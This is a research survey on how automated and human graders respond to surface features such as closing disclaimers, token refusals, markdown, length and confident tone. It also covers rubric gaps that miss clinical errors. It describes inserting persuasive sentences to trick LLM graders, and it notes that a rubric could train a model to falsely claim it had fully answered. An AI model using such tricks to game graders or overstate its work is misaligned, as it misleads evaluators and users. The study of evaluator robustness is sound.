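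Some openings changed far more verdicts. Adding a token refusal before an otherwise unchanged harmful reply flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts, compared with repeat noise of 0.5%. The same refusal flipped only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts, which is below that grader's repeat noise. An opening that presented the material as part of a course flipped 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts, but only 1.0% of GPT-4o mini's.

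These errors mostly persisted when the researchers graded each edited reply three times and took the majority verdict. The token refusal still flipped 18.2% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts, compared with 19.9% under single grading. A different grading prompt reduced the single-grading figure to 1.7%, so instructions can matter as much as the choice of grader.

Both safety studies found weaker effects from closing sentences than from the strongest openings. Position may be part of the reason. In *Style Over Substance*, a disclaimer at the start flipped 2.8% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts and 2.2% of Llama Guard 4's, while the somewhat similar caveat at the end flipped none. But the wording also differed, and neither study moved the same sentence from the beginning to the end. A length limit also cut off about 60% of the replies in *Style Over Substance* mid-sentence, and a caveat after an unfinished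 sentence may look odd to a grader, unlike a normal ending.

### Small changes in scores

Walsh and Ivan tested closing sentences on ordinary answers instead of harmful ones. Their system, which uses models from the GPT-5 series, identifies relevant features in a student's answer and then weights them to produce a score from 1 to 5. They added different endings to 545 answers, which averaged only 54 words:

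| Text added at the end | Average score | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 3.12 | +0.01 |
| A stock sentence promising a respectful approach | 3.28 | +0.16 |

The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small.

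The restatement, the nearest thing to a closing summary in these experiments, made the answers 77% longer on average without raising the score. Naming the skill didn't raise it either. The stock sentence did, but "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner" at least describes a relevant behavior. Walsh and Ivan consider it partly meaningful, but also typical of the phrases that students memorize for such tests.

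An average can hide changes in individual scores. If an ending raises a hundred scores by half a point and lowers another hundred by half a point, the average doesn't change, but some answers cross the pass mark in each direction. The results therefore suggest that the first two endings cause little overall bias, but they don't show how many pass-or-fail verdicts those endings would change.

More openly manipulative sentences also had small effects on average. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted them into mathematical solutions that contained errors, and 14 graders scored the solutions from 0 to 5. The sentences included claims that an expert had checked the work, appeals to the grader's past judgments and requests to recognize the writer's effort. The largest increase in the main results was 8.0%, when an appeal to past judgments raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's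 average score on one set of problems from 3.88 to 4.19.

Hwang and colleagues tested four graders on six sets of problems and counted how often each kind of persuasive sentence raised the average score of faulty solutions. Appeals to the writer's effort raised it in 23 of 24 cases, but pleas for pity did so in only 7. Any increase counted, however small, so a sentence with no effect would be expected to raise the average in about half the cases. The results therefore don't show that pleas for pity help, and with Qwen 2.5 72B they lowered the average on all six sets. Even without any persuasion, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored the faulty solutions highly, with averages between 3.88 and 4.40 out of 5.

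*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) found that adding words that had no persuasive purpose and shouldn't affect the grade still made an automated grader less accurate. Replacing words with random synonyms reduced its accuracy more.

### Reversed sentences and irrelevant ones

Most of these experiments did not use a separate list of criteria for each question. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu (2026) tested two benchmarks that do, HealthBench and WildBench (a benchmark of general user requests). They damaged answers by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences or adding irrelevant ones, and measured how the score changed as they altered more of the answer.

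Reversing the meaning of sentences lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If a slope gives the change in score as the altered share of the answer rises from 0 to 1, then reversing half the sentences would lower a HealthBench score by about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Irrelevant additions had much less effect, often having to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by even a quarter.

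Sharma and colleagues treat this weak response as a flaw, because a good grader should penalize an answer full of irrelevant text. But an evaluator would want a weak response to a single polite sentence at the end. If the drop were proportional, an irrelevant sentence that made up one-twentieth of an answer would lower the score by less than 4%. That estimate assumes proportionality, and a stock ending may not affect the score the way an off-topic sentence does. A closing offer or disclaimer fits the conversation and could make a good impression, while random filler is unlikely to.

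The slope also suggests that reversing one sentence in a 20-sentence HealthBench answer would lower its score by only about 0.02 points on average, even if that sentence gave the dose of a dangerous drug. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Rubrics Fail*. They generated answers with OpenAI's o3, had another model insert one clinical error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, and graded both versions against the original rubric. The two versions often received identical scores on HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks.

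Twelve clinical reviewers looked at 117 of the edited HealthBench answers, two per answer, and in 80.3% of the reviews they judged that the error in the answer would change the diagnosis or the patient's management. The rubrics tended to catch an error if a criterion checked the relevant fact, and to miss it if the rubric writers hadn't anticipated it. In a separate experiment on difficult pairs of correct and false medical answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked specific facts from detailed rubrics, and the share of pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%.

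A rubric score can therefore ignore a polite ending and a dangerous error for the same reason, namely that no criterion covers either.

### Endings not yet tested

No published experiment appears to have added a disclaimer, summary or closing question to long answers and then graded them criterion by criterion. The closest studies do only part of this. *RubricRobustness* used question-specific rubrics but added irrelevant text to the answers, the two safety studies used realistic closing lines without question-specific rubrics, and Walsh and Ivan used short student answers. No study appears to have tested closing lines on graders released in 2026, either. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's graders date from 2023 and 2024, and *Style Over Substance* used small and mid-sized models rather than the strongest available.

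Graders differ too much for an evaluator to assume that newer ones are more robust, though they may well be. The same opening refusal flipped a fifth of one grader's correct verdicts and almost none of another's. An evaluator who relies on a particular grader would have to test it with the endings that the models being compared use.

A rubric may also require a stock sentence, like the disclaimer in DistressBench. *PReMISE* (2026) automatically derives 21 criteria for a dataset called HelpSteer3, one of which requires the answer to end with a sentence that "explicitly indicates the task has been fully addressed". A model that answers only two of a user's four questions would still satisfy the wording of this criterion by adding "That covers everything you asked". A model trained on such a rubric could learn to end every answer that way.

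## Do headings, lists and length change an automated grade?

Layout is harder to test than a closing sentence. A researcher can delete a final offer of help without changing the rest of the answer, but turning paragraphs into bullets usually means rewriting them, and the rewritten answer may be clearer or more complete than the original. The most controlled experiments change only the white space. In others, a model rewrites the answer in a different format, which is closer to how real answers differ but harder to control.

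### Blank lines, spaces and indentation

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) present software from the research organization RAND that edits answers and checks whether an automated grader still gives the expected grade. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on four benchmarks, and ran layout tests on three of them. One of the three, PERSUADE, contains student essays, which the graders scored from 1 to 6. The other two, HarmBench and FORTRESS, concern harmful requests, and the graders mostly gave yes-or-no verdicts. One layout edit added or removed blank lines between paragraphs, another put extra spaces inside lines, and a third indented lines.

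The table shows how often, on average, the four graders gave the expected grade. The first row is the baseline, for which they graded unchanged texts repeatedly.

| Text graded | Student essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Blank lines changed | 35.0% | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| Extra spaces | 52.5% | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| Indentation | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
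| Paraphrased | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |

The graders' 35% match rate after a change in blank lines was only slightly lower than their rate on unchanged essays. Their rate was higher on essays with extra spaces or indentation than on unchanged ones, but the added spaces can't have caused the improvement. These figures mostly reflect how rare exact matches are on a six-point scale.

On average, the graders missed the expected essay score by 0.83 points on unchanged essays, 0.50 with extra spaces, 0.68 with indentation and 1.30 with changed blank lines. Only changing the blank lines produced larger errors than repeat grading, and it did so for three of the four graders.

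On HarmBench, all three layout edits scored below the baseline on average, by 6 to 18 points. With extra spaces, however, Llama 4 Maverick's rate of expected verdicts rose from 38% to 93%, while the other three graders' rates fell from about 70% or more to less than 50%. Extra spaces may have confused those three, but it would be surprising if they made Llama 4 Maverick more than twice as accurate. On FORTRESS, the edits scored 1 to 11 points below the baseline.

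The samples are also tiny. Dev and colleagues describe ten items per test, although the HarmBench percentages imply fifteen. Ten essays and four graders give 40 verdicts, so a result near 40% has a margin of error of about 15 points, or more if the graders tend to misjudge the same essays.

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes reduce reliability more than changes in wording do. Their HarmBench results support this, but their FORTRESS results, as they acknowledge, show the reverse. For essays, the answer depends on the measure. Paraphrased essays got the expected score more often than reformatted ones, but their average error, 0.95 points, was larger than that of essays with extra spaces or indentation. The study gives some reason to suspect that white space affects safety verdicts, but almost none to think that it affects essay scores.

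GPT-4o mini made the edits, and a model asked to change a text's spacing can also change its words. The researchers reviewed the edited texts for these benchmarks and found nothing to correct, but a short program could have added the blank lines without that risk.

### Markdown against plain prose

Chatbots usually format their answers in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold type, bullets and code. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. Five graders compared the answers in each pair and could declare a tie, which was the expected verdict. The style bias is the share of comparisons that markdown wins minus the share that prose wins, so it is +1 if markdown always wins.

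The study's first version reported style biases of 0.76 to 0.92, while the revised version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, reports 0.10 to 0.76. In the original pairs, the markdown answer always came first, so a grader that favored the first answer would also seem to favor markdown. For the revision, Soumik added a copy of each pair in the opposite order and averaged the results.

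Order may not explain the whole change. GPT-4o's score fell from at least 0.76 to 0.10. If its verdicts on the original pairs stayed the same, it must have favored prose by at least 0.56 when prose came first. Yet position had almost no effect (at most 0.04) when Soumik showed the graders two identical answers. That test could miss a position bias, because a grader can easily call identical answers a tie but may fall back on order when two equally good answers look different. Soumik also seems to have rerun the graders between the versions, since GPT-4o's baseline verdicts on one benchmark include 34 ties in the first version and 14 in the revised one. The study accessed GPT-4o under a name that can point to different releases over time, so part of the drop may come from a change in the model.

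The revised results also vary by subject:

| Subject | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |
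| Average | +0.76 | +0.72 | +0.68 | +0.40 | +0.10 |

Each subject's figure comes from only 20 comparisons, but the pattern makes sense. Headings and code blocks help a reader follow a technical answer but add little to a story, so some of the preference for markdown may be a fair judgment about readability.

To check this, Soumik and a volunteer chose between the two formats in 30 of the pairs. They picked markdown 57% of the time and agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Two readers, one of them the study's author, are too few to show what people in general prefer. Llama picked markdown 73% of the time and prose 3%, a much stronger preference than its average of +0.40, so its figure may still include an advantage from order. The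 gap for the two Gemini models is probably too large for either problem to explain.

Other researchers have also had to revise a result of this kind. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) compared an answer written as a markdown bullet with the same answer in plain text. After the researchers fixed a fault in how they generated the test answers, another apparent bias disappeared. The effect of bullets remained but changed in size, and each of the three graders behaved differently.

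### Good formatting on the worse answer

When two answers have the same content, even a very weak preference can decide the result. Real comparisons usually involve answers of different quality, so it matters whether formatting can make a grader choose the worse one. JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark from Zhou and colleagues' *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tests this with pairs for which people had already chosen the better answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash added attractive formatting to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. It did the same with length in a separate set of pairs. The researchers kept only the edited pairs where Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the human choice, 304 for formatting and 291 for length.

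The table shows how many of each grader's correct choices became wrong after the edits:

| Grader | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 12.2% | 13.0% |
| o4-mini | 13.7% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6% | 22.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.4% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.1% | 66.0% |
| Auto-J 13B (specialized grader) | 61.9% | 73.8% |

Of the twelve kinds of edit in the benchmark, formatting misled Claude 3.7 Sonnet the most, changing almost four times as many of its correct choices as a confident tone did. The newer models were clearly harder to mislead than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the edits still misled all of them some of the time.

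These figures show how a grader performs in a difficult case, not how often formatting misleads it in ordinary use. The edits improve the look of the worse answer and make the better one plainer, whereas in practice the better answer is often also the better formatted one. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a similar design for mathematics, with wrong solutions set out in professional notation under step headings and correct ones in plain text. JudgeBiasBench could also understate the effect, because it removed any pair whose formatting had misled Gemini 2.5 Pro.

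### Preferences that people don't share

Most of these studies begin with a list of suspected biases. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, instead uses disagreements between people and models to find them. Its method, HUB-J, has three steps:

1. Collect cases in which an automated grader and the human annotators chose different answers, and look for features that the grader's choices have in common.
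2. Take cases in which they agreed, rewrite the answers to change one of those features, and count how often the grader reverses its choice.
3. Use a regression to estimate the effect of each feature, and subtract that effect from later judgments.

EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a study that started with 1,830 cases, from five public datasets, in which a model disagreed with a unanimous human judgment, and then measured five features. Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed an average of 28.6% of the graders' choices, and 39.4% of GPT-4o's. The average was 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for a narrative structure.

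The article's subheading gives 28.6% as the average for all five features, but its breakdown shows that this figure is for lists alone. The average for all five is 16.0%.

Even the figure for lists may reflect more than layout. A "comprehensive list" sounds like one that covers more points, and a reader could reasonably prefer an answer that covers more. A focus on implementation, meaning practical steps, is even closer to substance. The reported rates also don't subtract the reversals that would occur if the grader judged the same pair again.

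Because HUB-J starts from disagreements between people and models, it doesn't treat every preference for lists as a mistake. If both favor lists for recipes, recipes won't appear among the disagreements. For the same reason, HUB-J can't find a bias that the annotators share with the models, such as giving too much credit to a tidy answer.

### Longer answers

The common belief that automated graders favor longer answers is only partly right. Soumik tested it with 50 pairs made up of a short answer and an expanded one. On average, the expanded answers were 2.8 times as long and mostly added filler. The bias is positive if the grader prefers the longer answer:

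| Grader | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.20 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.24 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | −0.24 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.76 | −0.12 |

In the first version, all five graders seemed to prefer shorter answers. In the revised version, three prefer longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 leans toward shorter ones, and GPT-4o is close to neutral. The results changed because the first version labeled every "expanded" answer as the longer one, although in 16 of the 50 pairs the model that wrote it had made it shorter than the original. The revised version used word counts to determine which answer was longer.

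The results depend heavily on those 16 pairs. If the graders' verdicts didn't change between the versions, the two sets of figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the longer answer in all 16. In the other 34 pairs, where the expansion had worked, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama favored the longer answer only slightly (+0.12 and +0.18), and Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favored the shorter one (−0.65). An answer that shrank when a model tried to expand it may have lost something useful, so in the 16 pairs the graders may have been responding more to quality than to length.

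All five graders could recognize when a longer answer was better. Soumik cut 25 thorough answers from an average of 485 words to 182, and the graders chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time.

Researchers have also looked for a length effect in existing verdicts, without editing any answers. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) fitted a regression to GPT-4's judgments on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and found that longer answers did better, with an estimated effect of 0.163 (95% confidence interval 0.058 to 0.268). But longer answers may also be better answers, and a regression can correct for that only if it includes a good measure of quality.

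The measured effect of answer length can depend on the test. GPT-4o showed almost no overall preference for longer or shorter answers in Soumik's revised figures, but EconoTimes reports that in HUB-J it reversed 36.6% of its choices when the researchers changed the length of answers. Both results can be true if GPT-4o favors the longer answer in some pairs and the shorter one in others, because these preferences cancel out in Soumik's score. The HUB-J edits may also have changed the content of the answers.

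The RAND study also included longer and shorter rewrites. On the essays, the graders gave the expected score to 42.5% of the longer versions and 47.5% of the shorter ones, both above the 37.5% baseline. On FORTRESS, the figures were 65% and 72.5%, both below the 83.3% baseline. These rates measure how often grades matched the expected score, so they don't show whether longer versions got higher grades.

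The effect of length therefore varies, so an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every grader's scores. The restatements that Walsh and Ivan added to students' answers didn't raise the scores, but seven of the eleven JudgeBiasBench graders that compare two answers directly were misled more often by length than by formatting. Filler and useful detail both add words, and graders differ in how well they tell them apart.

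### Attempts to reduce these biases

Soumik compared nine ways of running a grader, including an ordinary prompt as the baseline. One method judged each pair in both orders and declared a tie if the verdicts differed. Another had the grader score five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, from 1 to 10. A third required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. A "combined" method used all three. The other four used repeated votes by one model, votes by several models, a reference answer, and a larger combination of methods.

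The main test was agreement with human preferences on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. The table shows the best method for each grader in the revised results, among those that Soumik tabulated:

| Grader | Best method | Gain in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Combined | 11.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Combined | 7.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Combined | 4.5 points |
| GPT-4o | Both orders | 2.0 points |
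| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Both orders | 0.8 points |

Only the gains for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are clearly larger than chance after a correction for multiple testing. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined method reached the highest agreement, 71.0%, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% at about fifteen times the cost.

These rankings also changed between versions. In the first version, the combined method raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement by only 1.2 points, and judging both orders raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 4.6 points instead of 0.8. An evaluator who used the first version to choose a method for one of these graders might have chosen differently a few months later.

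A grader can agree more with people and still be just as influenced by layout, because the people may like headings too. The first version did measure style bias, which the combined method reduced from an average of 0.84 to 0.58. But markdown always came first in the pairs used for this measurement, so some of the reduction may come from removing the advantage of first place.

The first version also tested the methods on LLMBar, which is closer to the problem of surface cues because the worse answer in each pair has superficially attractive features. The combined method improved Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 73.5% to 80.0% but made the other four graders worse, with Llama falling from 65.5% to 53.5%. Judging both orders turns conflicting verdicts into ties, and on LLMBar a tie is always wrong. Step-by-step analysis raised all five graders' accuracy by 1.5 to 13 points.

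The correction in HUB-J adjusts the grader's verdicts after they are made, without retraining the grader or changing its prompt. According to EconoTimes, it reversed about 31.8% of the shifts caused by the biases. Such a correction can do harm if the feature it corrects for tends to accompany good answers, as *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found for length in simulations.

### When the grader sees only one answer

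Soumik's results, the HUB-J figures and those in the earlier JudgeBiasBench table all come from comparing two answers. A rubric grader usually scores one answer at a time, and the same preference can have a much smaller effect then.

Suppose a grader gives markdown answers an extra 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. If it compares two answers with identical content, one of them in markdown, and never declares a tie, the markdown answer wins every time and the style bias is +1.00. If it scores each answer alone, with a pass mark of 7 and scores spread evenly between 4 and 9, the extra 0.1 points turns a fail into a pass for only 2% of answers. Tripathi and colleagues found a lower reversal rate for separate scores, which is consistent with this.

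Some of the evidence does concern single answers, including the RAND tests, with the weaknesses described above. JudgeBiasBench also includes seven reward models, which developers use to train chatbots and which score each answer without seeing the other one. The formatting edits turned between 20.4% and 50.2% of their correct choices into wrong ones, so layout must have affected the scores of individual answers. For six of the seven, formatting caused more mistakes than length did. But a reward model gives one overall score and has no criteria to check, so a pleasant appearance can influence it more than it can influence a grader asked whether an answer mentions low blood sugar.

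The rubric's layout can also affect the grade. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that graders choosing a score from a list of described levels favor levels at certain places in the list. They also note that this form of grading has been studied less than the others. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a 1 to 10 rubric for one answer at a time and instructs the grader not to penalize writing style, but it varies the students' writing style, not headings or lists.

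A researcher could test the effect of formatting directly by removing the bold headings and bullet marks from the HealthBench diabetes answer, keeping every sentence, and having the grader judge both versions several times on all six criteria. The heading "Safety monitoring" would need a separate test because it nearly repeats the wording of a criterion. If removing it changes that verdict but not the others, the grader is relying on the heading's words. If removing the bullets changes several unrelated verdicts, the tidy layout is probably creating a halo effect. None of these studies separates the effect of a heading's words from that of the layout, so an evaluator who finds that headings raise rubric scores wouldn't yet know whether to change the criteria or the grader.

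## Are human graders swayed by the same features?

Researchers usually judge an automated grader by how well it agrees with people, as OpenAI did when it compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of physicians. That comparison can reveal a grader's bias toward surface cues only if the people don't share it. Psychologists and education researchers have studied such biases for about a century, mostly in ratings of people and of student essays. Fewer experiments have tested people who grade model answers.

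### The halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated with the ratings of character (0.64), leadership (0.58) and physique (0.51). Intelligence and physique are unlikely to be that closely related, so the judge's general opinion of each cadet probably affected all the ratings.

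In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) point out that correlations can't prove a halo effect, because good qualities may really occur together. So they ran an experiment in which 118 students each watched one of two videotaped interviews with the same Belgian instructor, who acted warm and respectful in one and cold and distrustful in the other. The students then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. The reported statistics correspond to effect sizes of about 0.9 for appearance and 0.7 for both mannerisms and accent, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

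The instructor might have smiled more in the warm interview, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both versions without sound to another 34 students. These students' ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the two. But a silent video can't rule out a change in his accent.

The students didn't notice the effect, and most of those asked said that their liking for the instructor had not influenced their other ratings. Students who saw the cold version even thought that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, rather than the reverse. An evaluator will therefore learn little by asking human graders whether a polite ending affects them.

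### Handwriting, spelling and print

Essay marking is closer to rubric grading, and researchers have often tested it by giving graders different versions of the same text. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) combined the results of such experiments. In the table, a negative effect size means that the changed version got a lower score.

| Change to the text | Comparisons | Average effect size |
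|---|---|---|
| Poor handwriting, school essays | 5 | −1.03 |
| Poor handwriting, college essays | 4 | −0.39 |
| Grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 |
| Typed instead of handwritten | 7 | −0.48 |
| Spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 |

An effect of −1.03 would move an average school essay from the 50th percentile to about the 15th. The handwriting was poor but readable, and graders in most of the handwriting, spelling and grammar experiments were scoring content. But graders received no training in any of the handwriting experiments, and most of those experiments used only one or two essays, so the effect may be smaller in a well-run exam.

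Typed essays scored lower even though nearly all of those experiments included training for the graders. Russell and Tao (2004) studied the reasons in *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*. They typed out 60 handwritten essays by eighth-grade students, mistakes included. Eight graders, none of whom saw the same essay twice, applied a state rubric that scored topic development separately from grammar and spelling. Two graders scored each version, for a combined maximum of 20 points. The handwritten essays averaged 15.3 points and the typed copies 14.0. Most of the gap came from the scores for topic development, even though both versions had the same text.

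Earlier interviews with graders had suggested some explanations for the gap: mistakes are easier to see in print, readers expect typed work to be more polished, and handwriting makes some of them feel closer to the writer. Correcting the spelling raised the typed essays to 14.8, but the increase could be due to chance. Printing them in a font that imitates handwriting raised them to 15.8. The font closed the gap at least partly because several graders found it hard to read and some said they had scored on a general impression.

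A German study found the opposite effect. In *Presentation-mode effects in large-scale writing assessments* (Canz, Hoffmann and Kania, 2020), intensively trained graders scored 430 essays in both forms and gave the typed versions about 0.1 scale points more for content and for style. Human graders, like automated ones, can therefore react to the same feature in opposite ways.

Underlining is the closest parallel to bold text and headings in this research. In *The effect of variations in handwriting and print on evaluation of student essays*, Klein gave 53 teachers compositions that experts had graded at 80%, and varied the legibility, the writing tool, and the use of color or underlining. The biases added up when an essay had several of these features.

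### Beginnings and endings

*Effects of Introductions and Conclusions in Assessment of Student Essays* (Townsend et al., 1993) kept the body of each essay the same and varied the quality of either the introduction or the conclusion. The undergraduate graders responded more to the introduction.

Gardiner (2004), in *Composition Evaluation as an Unfolding Process*, also found that early passages affect grades more than later ones. He placed altered essays in a real scoring session of Georgia's statewide college writing test. Some had most of their errors in the first half and others in the second. The graders seldom revised the impression they had formed from the first half. In a second study, where graders recorded ratings as they read, late flaws generally lowered an essay's ratings less than early ones. But when graders scored portfolios of several essays, they weighed each essay fairly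 accurately, in any reading order.

In the two safety studies, automated graders likewise reacted less to the closing sentences than to the strongest openings. But neither essay study shows how people react to a stock ending. An essay is supposed to have a conclusion, so a better one deserves some credit. The graders in Gardiner's first two studies also gave one overall rating, whereas someone checking an answer against a specific criterion has more reason to read to the end.

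### People who grade model answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports the most detailed experiment on tone. The researchers had language models summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Some models received a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then checked the answers for seven kinds of error, including factual mistakes, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group reported a factual error, leaving out refusals.

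| Tone requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

According to the researchers, the authoritative answers contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones. The crowdworkers reported errors in the authoritative answers less than a third as often. The researchers acknowledge that their labels aren't a neutral standard, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. Still, the confident tone seems to have led the crowdworkers to miss many mistakes.

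The crowdworkers could look facts up, and their instructions suggested Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median pay across the study was over £13 an hour. At that rate, they would have spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, so judging by tone would have been a tempting shortcut.

In the 2024 study of doubt and certainty, phrases of doubt left human graders' accuracy almost unchanged, perhaps because the graders had the correct answer in front of them and only had to compare. People may rely on tone mainly when checking the substance takes work, as it does for most long answers.

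Hosking and colleagues also found something like a halo effect between criteria. They sometimes showed the crowdworkers an answer written by a model for a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in it. Their instructions told them to judge each kind of error separately, and to judge facts regardless of the request. Giving people a list of criteria doesn't guarantee that they will judge each one independently either.

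Other crowdworkers rated overall quality on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem, and had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive an answer sounded, though neither link is necessarily causal.

The evidence on formatting is also observational. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed votes on Compar:IA, a French platform where people compare answers from two models. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19.0% higher odds of winning, after adjustment for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting. Between two otherwise equal answers, that would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. For lists, the increase was 6.6%. It was 16.8% without the adjustment for other formatting, because answers with lists tend to have headings and bold text too. The same model may use more bold text when its answer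 has more content, so the votes don't prove that people reward the formatting itself.

There appears to be no published experiment in which people graded long model answers with and without a closing offer, disclaimer or summary, so the size of their effect on human graders is unknown.

### What exam boards do about it

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 graders marked each script. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points. Grades in law also rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon.

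One remedy is a detailed marking scheme. In another German mock exam in Nagl's survey, the spread between graders was 5.25 points without a scheme and 2.94 with one. But schemes don't make graders equally strict, and another study found that shared criteria alone did not make law marking consistent. High-stakes exams therefore often add calibration, in which graders practice on the same scripts and compare their marks. Some boards also include scripts with known scores to catch graders who become stricter or more lenient over time.

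Training can also reduce a particular bias. Russell and Tao told four other graders about the effect of typed text, showed them examples and asked them to keep a mental count of the errors. The score gap between handwritten and typed essays fell from an effect size of 0.47 to a negligible 0.06. An earlier experiment with a similar approach reduced the gap by only about a quarter, and four graders are too few to show that training generally solves the problem.

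Examiners can also hide the candidate's name. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Landy and Sigall in which male students rated an essay higher if they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially if the essay was poor. Anonymous marking removes that influence, but the grader still sees the layout and tone. Marking everyone's first question before anyone's second can keep a brilliant first answer from raising the grade for the next one, but the last line of an answer can still affect the grade for that answer.

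Double marking reduces random disagreement, and a standard formula predicts by how much. If one grader has a reliability of r, the average of k independent graders has a reliability of

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays. The reliability was 0.58 for a single professor and 0.96 for the average of all 17, as the formula predicts. By the same formula, the average of two graders would have a reliability of 0.73. The graders need to work independently, because graders tend to move toward a grade they have already seen. German constitutional law nevertheless allows the second examiner to see the first examiner's grade.

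Reliability measures only whether graders rank the scripts the same way. If all 17 professors gave extra credit for length, averaging their grades would not remove that preference, and sharing it would make the grades look more reliable. Comparing the grades with known scores would not reveal the preference either if the people who set those scores shared it.

### When agreement hides a bias

The same problem arises when evaluators compare an automated grader with people. Suppose both judge whether answers explain a drug's side effects. Half the answers have headings, and 60% of the answers in each half meet the criterion. A grader swayed by headings wrongly accepts half of the inadequate answers that have them and makes no other mistakes. If people and the automated grader are both swayed, assume they wrongly accept the same answers.

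| Who is swayed | Agreement, with headings | Agreement, without headings | Marked "met" by people, with headings | Marked "met" by automated grader, with headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Only the automated grader | 80% | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Only the people | 80% | 100% | 80% | 60% |

If headings sway both the human and the automated graders, or neither, the two agree perfectly. If headings sway only one, the two agree less often on answers with headings, but the drop doesn't show which one is biased. An evaluator who treats the human verdicts as correct would blame the automated grader even when the people were at fault. In practice, two biased graders would not always make the same mistakes, so they would sometimes disagree, but both would still favor the answers with headings.

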